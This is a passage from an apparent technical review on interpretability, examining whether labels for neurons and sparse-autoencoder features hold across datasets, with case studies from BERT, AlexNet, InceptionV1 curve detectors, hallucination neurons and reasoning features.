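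Even a good metric gives little weight to rare cases when it is computed on ordinary text. Suppose "2000" appears 100 times as often as "2001". The label "2000 and 2001" gets a correlation and an F1 of about 0.995 over the whole corpus for the neuron that fires only on "2000". That score is a fair measure of how well the label predicts the neuron's activity on ordinary text, but it is almost useless for finding out whether the neuron responds to "2001". A handful of sentences containing "2001" would test that better than another million random passages.

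Inputs missing from the test set are a harder problem, because no metric can take them into account. All 18 metrics compare a list of activations with a list of which inputs fit the label. If every clear curve in a collection of photographs belongs to a clock, and every clock shows a clear curve, the labels "clocks" and "curves" produce identical lists and must get identical scores. A larger random sample can show that exceptions are rare among similar photographs. If a random sample of 50,000 contains no exceptions, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.006% of such photographs are exceptions. But this result doesn't extend to other kinds of picture, such as Cammarata and colleagues' computer-drawn curves.

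## Whether neuron labels hold beyond the examples they came from

A direct way to test whether a neuron's label depends on its dataset is to label the neuron again using a different dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They found a neuron's top-activating sentences in each of four text datasets and had people look for a pattern in each set. The four descriptions should have matched if the neuron responded to one concept, but they usually differed.

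### One neuron, several labels

BERT's final layer represents a sentence as a list of numbers, and Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron. Annotators read sets of sentences and noted any pattern they saw, without knowing how the researchers had chosen the sentences. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for 25 neurons, and others contained those for 33 random directions, each a randomly weighted sum of all the numbers. Another 29 sets contained random sentences.

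| Source of the sentences | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for neurons | 80% |
| Top sentences for random directions | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

The annotators found few patterns in random sentences, so top-activating sentences usually had something in common. But they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections, and a label that held in all four would have given only one. With patterns in 80% of the sets, a neuron had a pattern in about 3.2 of the four collections on average. If no set had more than one pattern, each pattern appeared in only about 1.3 collections on average. One neuron received confident but incompatible descriptions from three collections.

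A polysemantic neuron could produce this result by responding to dogs in one collection and tax law in another. The random directions suggest a simpler explanation, which is that top sentences can show a pattern even when the model doesn't use the direction. Nobody had any reason to think that BERT used those particular mixtures, yet their top sentences showed patterns about as often as the neurons' did. In Poldrack's terms, finding a pattern has a Bayes factor of 0.80/0.82, or about 1, so it provides essentially no evidence that a direction is a neuron rather than a random mixture.

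### Why any direction can look meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations. Each collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so it fills its own region of the space. Nearby sentences tend to be about similar things, so those at the edge of a region in any given direction will often share a topic. The annotators' readiness to see patterns also contributes a little.

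Latitude works in much the same way. The northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking, while the northernmost towns in France are on or near the coast around Dunkirk. A researcher who labelled latitude from the Italian towns might call it "German-speaking", and one who used the French towns might call it "seaside". Each label would be correct for the towns it was based on. Neighbouring towns tend to share a language and a landscape, so the extremes of most other compass directions would look meaningful too.

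Sentences from a different collection might expose the problem, but new sentences from the same collection would not, because the most extreme ones would come from the same edge of that collection.

The study was small and could have missed a modest difference between neurons and random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that it reported no confidence intervals. The result may also depend on which neurons the researchers chose. BERT's final sentence representations lack a non-linear step applied to each neuron separately, which may encourage neurons to line up with concepts. Bau and colleagues' channels do have such a step, and they matched far more concepts than random mixtures did. So the study is good evidence that a pattern in the top examples can be an accident of the dataset, but weaker evidence that neurons in general are no more meaningful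 than random directions.

### Object detectors scored on every picture

Several groups have reported units in image networks that detect particular objects. Gale, Martin and colleagues tested about 5,200 units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, on all 721,536 ImageNet pictures it had classified correctly (*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, 2020).

An earlier method had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed the same kind of object. By that standard, one AlexNet unit is an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies. The other pictures give a very different impression:

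| Pictures counted | Monarchs | Others | Forward probability | Reverse probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 strongest activations | 59 | 1 | 5% | 98% |
| Any activation above zero | 1,169 | about 120,000 | 94% | 1% |

The Monarch unit is a real version of the dog unit. Its label is nearly perfect for the highest activations but almost always wrong over the whole range. Even at the intermediate threshold that best separated Monarchs from other pictures, nearly all the pictures above it showed something else. Gale and colleagues call the share of pictures above a threshold that don't show Monarchs a false alarm rate, but it is one minus the reverse probability. The usual false alarm rate is the share of non-Monarch pictures on which the unit fires, which is about 17% if any activation above zero counts as firing.

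No other unit did much better. Gale and colleagues also measured the share of a class's pictures that activated a unit more strongly than any picture from another class. The highest share for any unit was 8%, again for Monarchs.

This is strong evidence that the units don't detect whole objects, but the standard is hard to meet. Gale and colleagues suggest that a detector might reasonably need more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Only about one picture in 580 shows a Monarch, so a unit that fired on just over half of the Monarchs would have to fire on fewer than one in a thousand of the other pictures. The researchers also compared units only with ImageNet's own classes. They think the Monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs, and a label for that feature might be accurate.

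Network Dissection had used its own annotated pictures to label some units in later classifiers as bus detectors. Gale and colleagues also tested the highest-scoring bus unit from each of three networks on ImageNet, which has three classes of bus. On average, the units responded more to buses than to other pictures, but none met the 75% standard, and at least one had no pictures from the bus classes among its top 60. The change of dataset doesn't explain all of this failure, because Network Dissection also used a much lower threshold for calling a unit a detector.

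### Inputs built to excite a unit

Researchers can also construct an input instead of taking one from a dataset. In feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise a unit's activation. The result can't reflect a quirk of the test pictures, so the method might seem to avoid the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found.

However, people often can't interpret the pictures generated for a unit. Gale and colleagues used an image generator to make 100 realistic pictures for each unit, then asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object in common. For 59% of AlexNet's output units, at least 80% of the volunteers said yes, and the object they named nearly always matched the unit's class. In two hidden layers, only 3% to 4% of units reached that level of agreement. Even for those units, the named object matched the class of the photograph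 that activated the unit most only about a quarter to a third of the time.

A clear visualisation can also be wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a unit that fires on feathers but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They started with one unit for feathers and another for doughnuts, and added a small classifier that could tell photographs from artificial images with 99.5% accuracy. The new unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is an artificial image. The visualisation program works only with artificial images, so it produces a doughnut. The researchers did the same for every unit in the network's last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

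Few networks will contain a deliberate trick like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary network. In each layer, they compared the activations from a visualisation of a class with those from photographs of the same class. A score of 1 meant they were as similar as the activations from two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant they were only as similar as those from photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. A visualisation of a cat could therefore strongly activate the cat unit at the end of the network even though most of the earlier layers processed it quite differently from a photograph of a cat.

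Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on predicting a unit's activation from its extremes. Suppose the activation always lies between 0 and 1, and we know only the inputs that produce its lowest and highest values. If we guess 0.5 for every other input, we will never be wrong by more than 0.5. No other way of using the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because another network could have the same extremes and behave differently everywhere else. This is a worst-case result, so ordinary units may be more predictable, but top-activating examples have the same weakness because they also show only extreme responses.

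Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore but not to confirm. This is close to the modest view of labels.

#### Ideal inputs for BERT's neurons

The method is harder to apply to language models because text is made of separate words, which a program can't adjust gradually. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), who call their results "a cautionary tale", avoided this problem by letting the program mix any of BERT's 30,522 vocabulary items in any amounts.

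Ideal one-word inputs built for each of 924 neurons produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron produced an average of 1.3, about 3% as much. The ideal inputs didn't resemble real words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, less than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of neurons, the word nearest to the ideal input was not the real word that activated the neuron most.

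Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words and that describing them with words is unfaithful. That conclusion is too strong if a label is only meant to predict how a neuron responds to text. BERT never receives these mixtures in normal use, so a label could be right about every real sentence without predicting how the neuron responds to them. The researchers acknowledge that their inputs may be adversarial, meaning that they exploit quirks in parts of the space that real text never reaches.

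Their results for groups of neurons are more informative. For each of 100 words, they picked the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and built an input to activate the whole group. With groups of 10 neurons, the original word was never the closest word to that input. With groups of 250, it was the closest for 67% of words. The method is somewhat circular, since the word determines which neurons are in the group, but this applies equally to the groups of 10. The difference fits the view that BERT spreads information about a word over many neurons.

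### The sentiment neuron

One of the best-known neuron labels comes from OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). OpenAI trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative, and the company wrote that it contained "almost all of the sentiment signal".

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this on four sets of reviews. They trained simple classifiers to predict sentiment from all the network's units, from the sentiment neuron alone, and from all units except that neuron.

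| Dataset | All units | Sentiment neuron only | All other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.8% | 88.5% | 91.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.4% | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| IMDB | 92.3% | 91.5% | 91.8% |

The label "sentiment" held up well, since the neuron alone classified sentiment correctly 85% to 91% of the time on every dataset. The claim that it contained almost all of the sentiment signal did not hold up, because the other units, without it, did slightly better. On the Stanford dataset, even 100 random units usually beat the sentiment neuron.

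These tests removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs, so they don't show whether the network itself needed it. OpenAI's researchers got better evidence on that point by overwriting the neuron's value while the network generated text, which let them control whether the text was positive or negative.

All four datasets contain reviews, like the network's training data, and Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier for each one. Their results therefore don't show how well the label holds for news articles or private letters. OpenAI had already warned that the network performed worse as text became less like reviews.

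Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in the Stanford dataset, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. One extra word barely affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten extra words reduced it to 50.3%. The classifier read the units only after the last character, so the ending had too much influence. When it averaged each unit over the whole review instead, the added words hardly changed its accuracy. Because these classifiers used every unit, we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the sentiment neuron.

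*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* later reported that, in larger language models, a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of tasks, and that changing activity along it affects the output. Sentiment therefore seems to be a robust concept for language models, although the best unit to label may be a direction that combines many neurons.

### Curve detectors

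The best-supported neuron labels are probably those of InceptionV1's curve neurons. *Curve Detectors* claims that ten neurons in one layer fire because of curves and not something that tends to accompany them, respond to many kinds of curve, have no important second function, and together cover every orientation.

To test these claims, the researchers rotated photographs that excited the neurons, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started. They also drew thousands of combinations of shape and angle by computer. The neurons responded to a wide range of curve sizes, and colour and brightness had little effect. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the corners were rounded. Feature visualisation kept producing curves even when the researchers rewarded the program for making varied images.

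For one of the ten neurons, Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated pictures, without seeing the activations. The sample covered the whole range of activations, and the groups separated clearly. Many of the pictures that fired the neuron but seemed to contain no curve turned out on closer analysis to have a faint one.

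The follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), worked out from the network's weights how earlier layers build the curve neurons, then set the weights of an artificial network by hand to do the same thing. On computer-drawn curves, the handmade neurons responded much like the originals. A working copy would be unlikely if the curve label only happened to fit a set of photographs.

These tests are convincing together because they have different weaknesses. Geirhos and colleagues' findings weaken the evidence from the visualisations but not from the drawn curves. The drawings are also free of ImageNet's coincidences, such as its many clocks. The hand-sorted photographs show that the label also fits ordinary pictures, which drawings alone could not show.

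Cammarata and colleagues describe the curve detectors as fragile because barely visible changes to a drawn curve could change a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. They also gave no overall forward and reverse probabilities. Strong firing is so rare that most of the pictures estimated to contain curves would fall in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all, and labelling errors there would dominate the result. Cammarata also began to see after-images of curves while sorting the pictures, which made faint curves hard to judge. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders find additional curve detectors, which fill gaps in orientation between the known ones.

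Very few neurons have been studied this closely. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family, but they spent months. They argue that the basics of most neuron families are clear at a glance, and for curves they were right. But people glancing at the top sentences also saw patterns in most of BERT's random directions, so a glance can't replace the later tests.

### Recent tests across datasets

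Most of this evidence comes from old models, and few papers from 2025 or 2026 test neuron labels on a different dataset. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which labels units in image networks, reports results on held-out parts of the datasets it uses. Liu and colleagues labelled neurons in three recent language models using both web pages and chatbot conversations, but they pooled the two sources rather than writing labels from the web pages and testing them on the conversations.

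*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* says that researchers often overlook the influence of the dataset. It gives the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy lungs but responds to markings used by one hospital. The paper derives guarantees for how far a label's score on a sample can differ from its true score. For 50,000 pictures and 1,000 possible labels, its formula for accuracy gives a margin of about one percentage point at 95% confidence. But the guarantee assumes the pictures all come from the same distribution. If every X-ray in the sample came from one hospital, the guarantee could hold for the label's score and the label could still fail on X-rays from another hospital.

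*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) labelled 64 neurons in a scene classifier using one annotated image collection, then tested the labels on pictures from Google Images. Half of the labels met the 80% standard that Dalal and colleagues had used in an earlier experiment, where 19 of 64 passed with a different network and collection.

Even when a label passes the test, the neuron's firing can be weak evidence that the labelled thing is present. The neuron labelled "snowy mountain" fired on 95% of snowy mountains and 53% of other pictures, a Bayes factor of 1.8. By that measure, its firing is weaker evidence of a snowy mountain than activity in Poldrack's cube was of language.

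*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested an earlier claim that a few neurons signal when a language model is about to make something up. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or got wrong every time. They trained a probe to tell the two groups apart using as few of the model's 348,160 neurons as possible. It selected 10 neurons for general trivia, 8 for biomedical questions and 4 for questions from web searches.

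Four neurons appeared in both the trivia and biomedical sets, one appeared in both the trivia and web sets, and none appeared in all three. This overlap is far greater than chance would produce, since two random sets of 10 and 8 neurons would share about 0.0002 neurons on average. But a researcher who labelled the neurons from one dataset would have missed most of those selected in another.

The signal carried over between datasets better than the list of selected neurons did. A probe trained on any one dataset did better than chance on each of the others. Cavus and colleagues explain this by noting that 19 of the 22 selected neurons had activations closely correlated with those of neurons the probe had left out. A probe that can use only a few neurons will pick one from such a group more or less arbitrarily. The selection also changed considerably when they resampled questions from the same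 dataset, so differences between datasets can't be the only reason for the low overlap.

The label "hallucination neurons" also fits poorly with what happened when Cavus and colleagues silenced the neurons selected for trivia. The model's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% after silencing random neurons in the same layers. They treat the drop as evidence that the neurons have a causal effect, but if the neurons caused the model to make things up, silencing them should have made its answers more accurate.

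## Whether labels on sparse features hold on new text

In published tests, failure rates for labels on sparse features range from a few per cent to 100%, mainly because researchers have tested different kinds of feature in different ways. These labels ought to hold up better on new text than labels on neurons do, because researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to get units that each need only one label.

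### Text that resembles a feature's own examples

Tian and colleagues measured how often features miss text that closely resembles what they fire on. In the test introduced earlier, a language model is given fifteen passages that activate a feature and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the ten that activate it. The model isn't given a label for the feature. If it were, a new passage might fail to activate the feature either because the feature missed an instance or because the label was too broad. In early trials, giving the model an automatically generated label as well made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

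The main experiment used a dictionary of about a million features for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with interpretability scores (a type of explanation score) of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or less of the new text, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or less. Across all the features tested, the interpretability score correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24), so a high score is a poor guide to how much a feature misses.

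Ten passages is a small sample. A feature that fires on 70% of similar text would score 50% or less about 15% of the time, so the 82 probably include some features that scored low by chance. The same feature would score 20% or less only about once in 600 tries, so chance can't explain most of the 23.

A low score could also mean that the writing model had imitated the examples badly. To check this, people who didn't know where the passages came from rated 62 new passages that had failed to activate a feature, 24 real activating passages, and 16 passages written for other features. They judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. The researchers did at least some of the rating themselves, but the blinding makes this less of a concern.

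The result is good evidence that bad imitation doesn't explain most of the failures. It also matters for labels, although the test doesn't use them, because a person who can't tell the failed passages from the real ones would probably write a label that covers both. That label would be wrong about the failed passages, whether the feature is unreliable or tracks something narrower that people don't notice.

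These figures apply only to features that passed two filters. A feature needed at least fifteen activating examples in 2 million tokens of text, and it had to still fire on at least 90% of those examples after the researchers cut each one to about 21 tokens. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features passed, so the experiment leaves out most rare features and many that depend on longer passages.

The second filter is reasonable, because a feature that doesn't fire on a shortened copy of a real example probably won't fire on an imitation of it either. But people also read and use labels on features that this filter would remove. In a separate group of 112 smaller autoencoders, Tian and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 0.83 before the filter and 0.98 after it, so the roughly one-third of features it removed must have averaged only about 0.55.

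### Feature absorption

Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is one known cause of missed instances. It can happen when one concept is a special case of another. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a feature for mathematics does not fire on text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead.

The sparsity penalty can stop a general feature from firing on text that fits its label, for the same reason that it produced the "blue square" feature discussed earlier. Suppose a network represents an algebra passage by adding a vector for mathematics in general to one for algebra in particular. An algebra feature that points along their sum can reconstruct the activations by itself, at a lower penalty than two separate features. The mathematics feature then has nothing left to add, so it doesn't fire on the passage.

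Suppose a feature labelled "mathematics" does not fire on algebra, and 20% of mathematical passages are about algebra. The label's forward probability, the chance that the feature fires on a mathematical passage, is then at most 80%. The misses are systematic, so a researcher who used the feature to collect mathematical passages would get geometry and statistics but no algebra. Reading more of the passages that activate the feature would not reveal the gap.

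The imitation test might also miss it and give the feature a perfect score, because none of the fifteen examples would be about algebra and the instructions tell the writing model to avoid kinds of variation that the examples don't show. Text written from the label "mathematics" would be much more likely to include algebra, so the two kinds of test can catch different errors.

The Arabic-script feature from the one-layer model may be a real case, since a second Arabic-script feature fired on the prefix "al-", which the first one missed.

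### Dictionary size and the number of active features

Larger dictionaries seem to make missed instances more common. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often features fire. It also appeared in seven types of autoencoder, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Absorption may contribute, because a larger dictionary has more specific features that can fire in place of general ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

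They also found that, at a given dictionary size, features were more sensitive if the autoencoder allowed more of them to be active at once. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input, on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. The table gives the averages for rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

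| What the researchers varied | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept per input (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Keeping more features made the rare ones less reliable, while dictionary size had little effect. Common features were much more stable, staying active on about 96% of paraphrases even with the largest dictionary and 128 features kept.

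The researchers attribute the losses to features near the cutoff having almost equal scores. The gap in score between the last feature kept and the first one dropped was below 0.01 for 54% of texts when the autoencoder kept 128 features, compared with 10% when it kept 32. When scores are this close, a slight change in wording can reorder the features. In one case, a rare feature ranked 128th on the original text and 155th on the paraphrase, so it dropped out even though the meaning had not changed. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time.

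Reconstruction improved as rare features became less reliable. In the largest dictionary, the error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as the number of kept features rose from 32 to 128. A researcher who chose between autoencoders by reconstruction error alone would therefore pick the one with the least reliable rare features.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a training term that pushes features active on a text to outrank their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On texts not used to design the method, this raised rare-feature sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555. The gain was under 2 percentage points in a Qwen model, where sensitivity was already above 0.9, and Gemma 2 9B showed no gain.

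The two studies are hard to compare. Tian and colleagues excluded features without enough examples, while the losses in the TopK study were mostly in rare features. Keeping more features per input also tends to make each one fire more often, so the "rare" group at 128 features per input doesn't contain the same features as the group at 32. Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before checking which features were active, whereas Tian and colleagues looked for firing on individual tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, quadrupling the dictionary with the number of active features fixed lowered rare-feature sensitivity slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647, which fits Tian and colleagues' finding about dictionary size.

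A feature that stops firing when a text is paraphrased may be behaving correctly. If its label is "the word 'large'", it should stop firing when the paraphrase replaces "large" with "big". Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare features may track wording, and they leave open whether the lost features correspond to concepts people would recognise.

### Looking for reasoning features

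Watermelons and Arabic script are easy to identify in a text. Researchers also want features for more abstract things, such as the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. A common way to find these features is to compare a model's activations on reasoning text and on other text, then label the features whose activations differ most "reasoning". But reasoning text also uses words such as "wait", "but" and "let" more often, so a feature that responds only to those words would get the same label.

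In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features chosen in this way. They recorded each feature's highest activation on 1,000 samples of reasoning text and 1,000 samples of ordinary web text. They calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the 100 features with the highest values. They repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

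#### Inserting a few words

The researchers first found the words and short phrases that most activated each candidate feature in the reasoning text. They then inserted a few of these into ordinary web text, at the start, at scattered points, or in place of other words. A feature that tracks reasoning should not respond much to a recipe with "wait" and "therefore" inserted into it. They took each candidate's largest response across the insertion methods as its result.

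Combining the 14 sets of 100 candidates in their main results gives these shares:

| Response to inserted words | Cohen's d | Share of candidates | Range across the 14 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Weak | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that 45% to 90% of the candidates in each set responded to inserted words. These figures include weak responses, which can be very small. If activations were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that a text with the inserted words activated the feature more than an unaltered text only about 56% of the time. Strong responses are much better evidence that a candidate tracks particular words, but fewer than half of the candidates overall showed them.

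#### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then took 248 candidates with negligible responses and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for texts on which the label "reasoning" failed. They gave Gemini the words and passages that activated a feature, and it generated a hypothesis about what pattern the feature was detecting, then wrote text with that pattern but no reasoning. It also reworded reasoning passages that had strongly activated the feature, without changing the reasoning.

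A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it found at least three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the feature as a genuine reasoning feature or not.

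None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of a textbook problem, such as "We are given". These features carried some information about reasoning, since people use such phrases more when they reason. But the label would mislead someone who relied on it for a text that had only the phrases or only the reasoning.

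### Why sparsity may favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. They model the activations on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g.

Here v₁ is the direction of a simple cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The term b·g stands for everything about the reasoning that varies from text to text, such as how the writer phrases it and divides it into steps. It is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions, all perpendicular to v₁ and to one another. Its average squared length is b², regardless of k.

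An autoencoder with a sparsity penalty has to decide how much of h to keep. In this model, the best solution shrinks the size of every component by λ/2, where λ is the strength of the penalty, and sets a component to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue is a single large component, so it survives as a − λ/2. The rest consists of many components with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), and these get smaller as the number of directions grows. The theorem states that the average squared length of what survives is at most

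b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

Suppose the cue and the reasoning are equally strong, with a = b = 1, and λ is 0.5. The cue then keeps 0.75 of its strength. If the reasoning varies along only 4 directions, each component has a typical size of 0.5, and about 42% of the total squared length survives. If it varies along 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.25. The theorem's upper bound on the surviving share is then 1.4%, and the exact figure is about 0.2%.

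Unlike absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one, this mechanism involves no replacement feature. The autoencoder drops most of the reasoning because encoding each small part would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK autoencoders, where a fixed number of active features can capture only a small fraction of something spread over many directions.

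The argument depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning is spread across many directions while the cue is not. If a network represented backtracking mostly along one direction, that direction could survive as easily as "wait" does. The theorem therefore shows how sparsity could hide reasoning, but it is not evidence that this happens in real models. The researchers present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how autoencoders learn.

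### A strict definition and a persistent search

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature as one that fires reliably on reasoning, ignores phrases that merely accompany it, and stays stable when the reasoning is reworded. This is a reasonable standard for the claim that one feature represents reasoning in general, but few of the labels discussed so far would meet a similar standard. The definition also excludes features that respond partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning. The researchers accept that such features may exist, and that a model could spread information about reasoning over many features.

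The search shows that counterexamples exist, but not how common they are. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of the reasoning it should detect, and Gemini tries 100 paraphrases. Even if Gemini chose them at random, it would have about a 99.8% chance of finding at least three misses. A search guided by earlier results should do better. The 248 failures could therefore come from features that are wrong most of the time or from features that are wrong fairly rarely. Researchers could distinguish these cases only by measuring firing rates on reasoning and other text not selected for causing failures.

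Testing a feature with a well-supported label, such as one for Arabic script, would also help. If Gemini could find three counterexamples of each kind for that feature, the failure of every reasoning candidate would be much weaker evidence against their labels, and stronger evidence if it could not.

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on three features in Gemma 3 12B, amplifying each one while the model answered difficult math and science questions.

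| Feature amplified | Accuracy in mathematics | Accuracy in science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

They summarise these results as minimal changes or degradations, but several of the drops are large. On the science questions, two of the features pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. They had added up to twice each feature's maximum activation, which could disrupt a model whatever the feature represents. The drops are therefore poor evidence that the features help the model reason, but they don't show the features are unimportant either.

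### Revising a label after it fails

A counterexample can be used to improve a label as well as to reject it. Two of the researchers, Ma and Sojoudi, had already written about this with Pfrommer in a 2025 paper, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. In the last step of the 2026 procedure, Gemini writes a new description of each feature, covering the pattern that seems to activate it and when it does and does not fire.

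The revised label for one of the features that responded to "Let's break down" might be "phrases that announce a plan". If this label is right, the feature should fire on some texts without reasoning and not fire on reasoning that starts abruptly, both of which counted against the old label. The new label is also easier to test, because people can more easily agree on whether a passage contains such a phrase than on whether it contains reasoning.

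A revised label still needs new tests, because it will fit the counterexamples that led to it, just as the original label fitted the top-activating examples. A researcher could set aside some counterexamples before revising the label, or search for new ones afterwards. Without such a check, the easiest revision is to add every failed case to the description, which would eventually make the label as hard to refute as the claim that a brain region "integrates sensory and motor information".

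### Separating cues from concepts

The trouble with selecting features by contrast extends beyond single words. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 solutions for which a language model received high rewards in training with 1,000 for which it received low ones. They trained an autoencoder on the activations and found a small set of features that separated "good" from "bad" reasoning.

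But the good solutions were also more often complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of them and in 69% of the bad ones. Length, a properly closed reasoning section and a boxed answer were together enough to separate the groups with an AUC of 0.70, and a simple classifier based on the text's words and phrases reached 0.75 on held-out solutions. A label such as "good reasoning" could therefore describe a feature that responds mostly to finished answers. The study is small and based on single training runs, but its comparison with simple text cues takes little compute and could be run by anyone who selects features by contrasting two groups of texts.

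Training autoencoders on longer stretches of text has given a more hopeful result. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the averages. The idea is that a cue such as "wait" contributes little to an average over 100 tokens, while a change of plan may affect many of those tokens.

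For each of five kinds of reasoning, the researchers chose one feature per autoencoder and set a cutoff so that the feature fired on at most 5% of ordinary web documents. They then had a language model write two versions of the test passages, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words and another that kept cue words but removed the reasoning.

The chunk-level feature fired 66% of the time on passages that showed backtracking without the cue words, while the features from two token-level autoencoders each fired less than 5% of the time. The chunk-level feature was at least 13 times as likely to fire on these passages as on ordinary web text, a ratio that counts as strong evidence of backtracking by the convention Poldrack used for brain regions. Firing by the token-level features may have been no evidence of backtracking.

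However, this comparison put the token-level features at a disadvantage. The rewriting model was told to remove the words that had activated those features, and to keep those words in the passages without reasoning. It had no list of words to remove for the chunk-level features, which might have relied on cues that survived. Wang and colleagues defend the design by pointing out that someone searching for examples of backtracking will want to find those without obvious cue words. This is a good reason to prefer the chunk-level feature for that search, but the size of its lead depends partly on how the researchers chose the words.

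They also had a language model examine 1,000 random features from each autoencoder. It judged that 34.8% of the chunk-level features responded to a meaningful concept and not just to surface details, compared with 17.2% of the features from a token-level autoencoder. They gave it only passages that strongly activated the features, so these figures don't measure how reliably the features respond to the concepts in other text.

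### A different kind of text

Rewritten passages change the wording but usually keep the subject. A larger shift can make the dictionary itself fit the model less well. An autoencoder learns from its training text the directions along which a model's activations mainly vary. On other text, such as financial filings, the activations may vary along partly different directions. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the distance between the two sets of directions the faithfulness gap. They prove that a larger gap raises the minimum avoidable error when the old directions have to represent the new activations.

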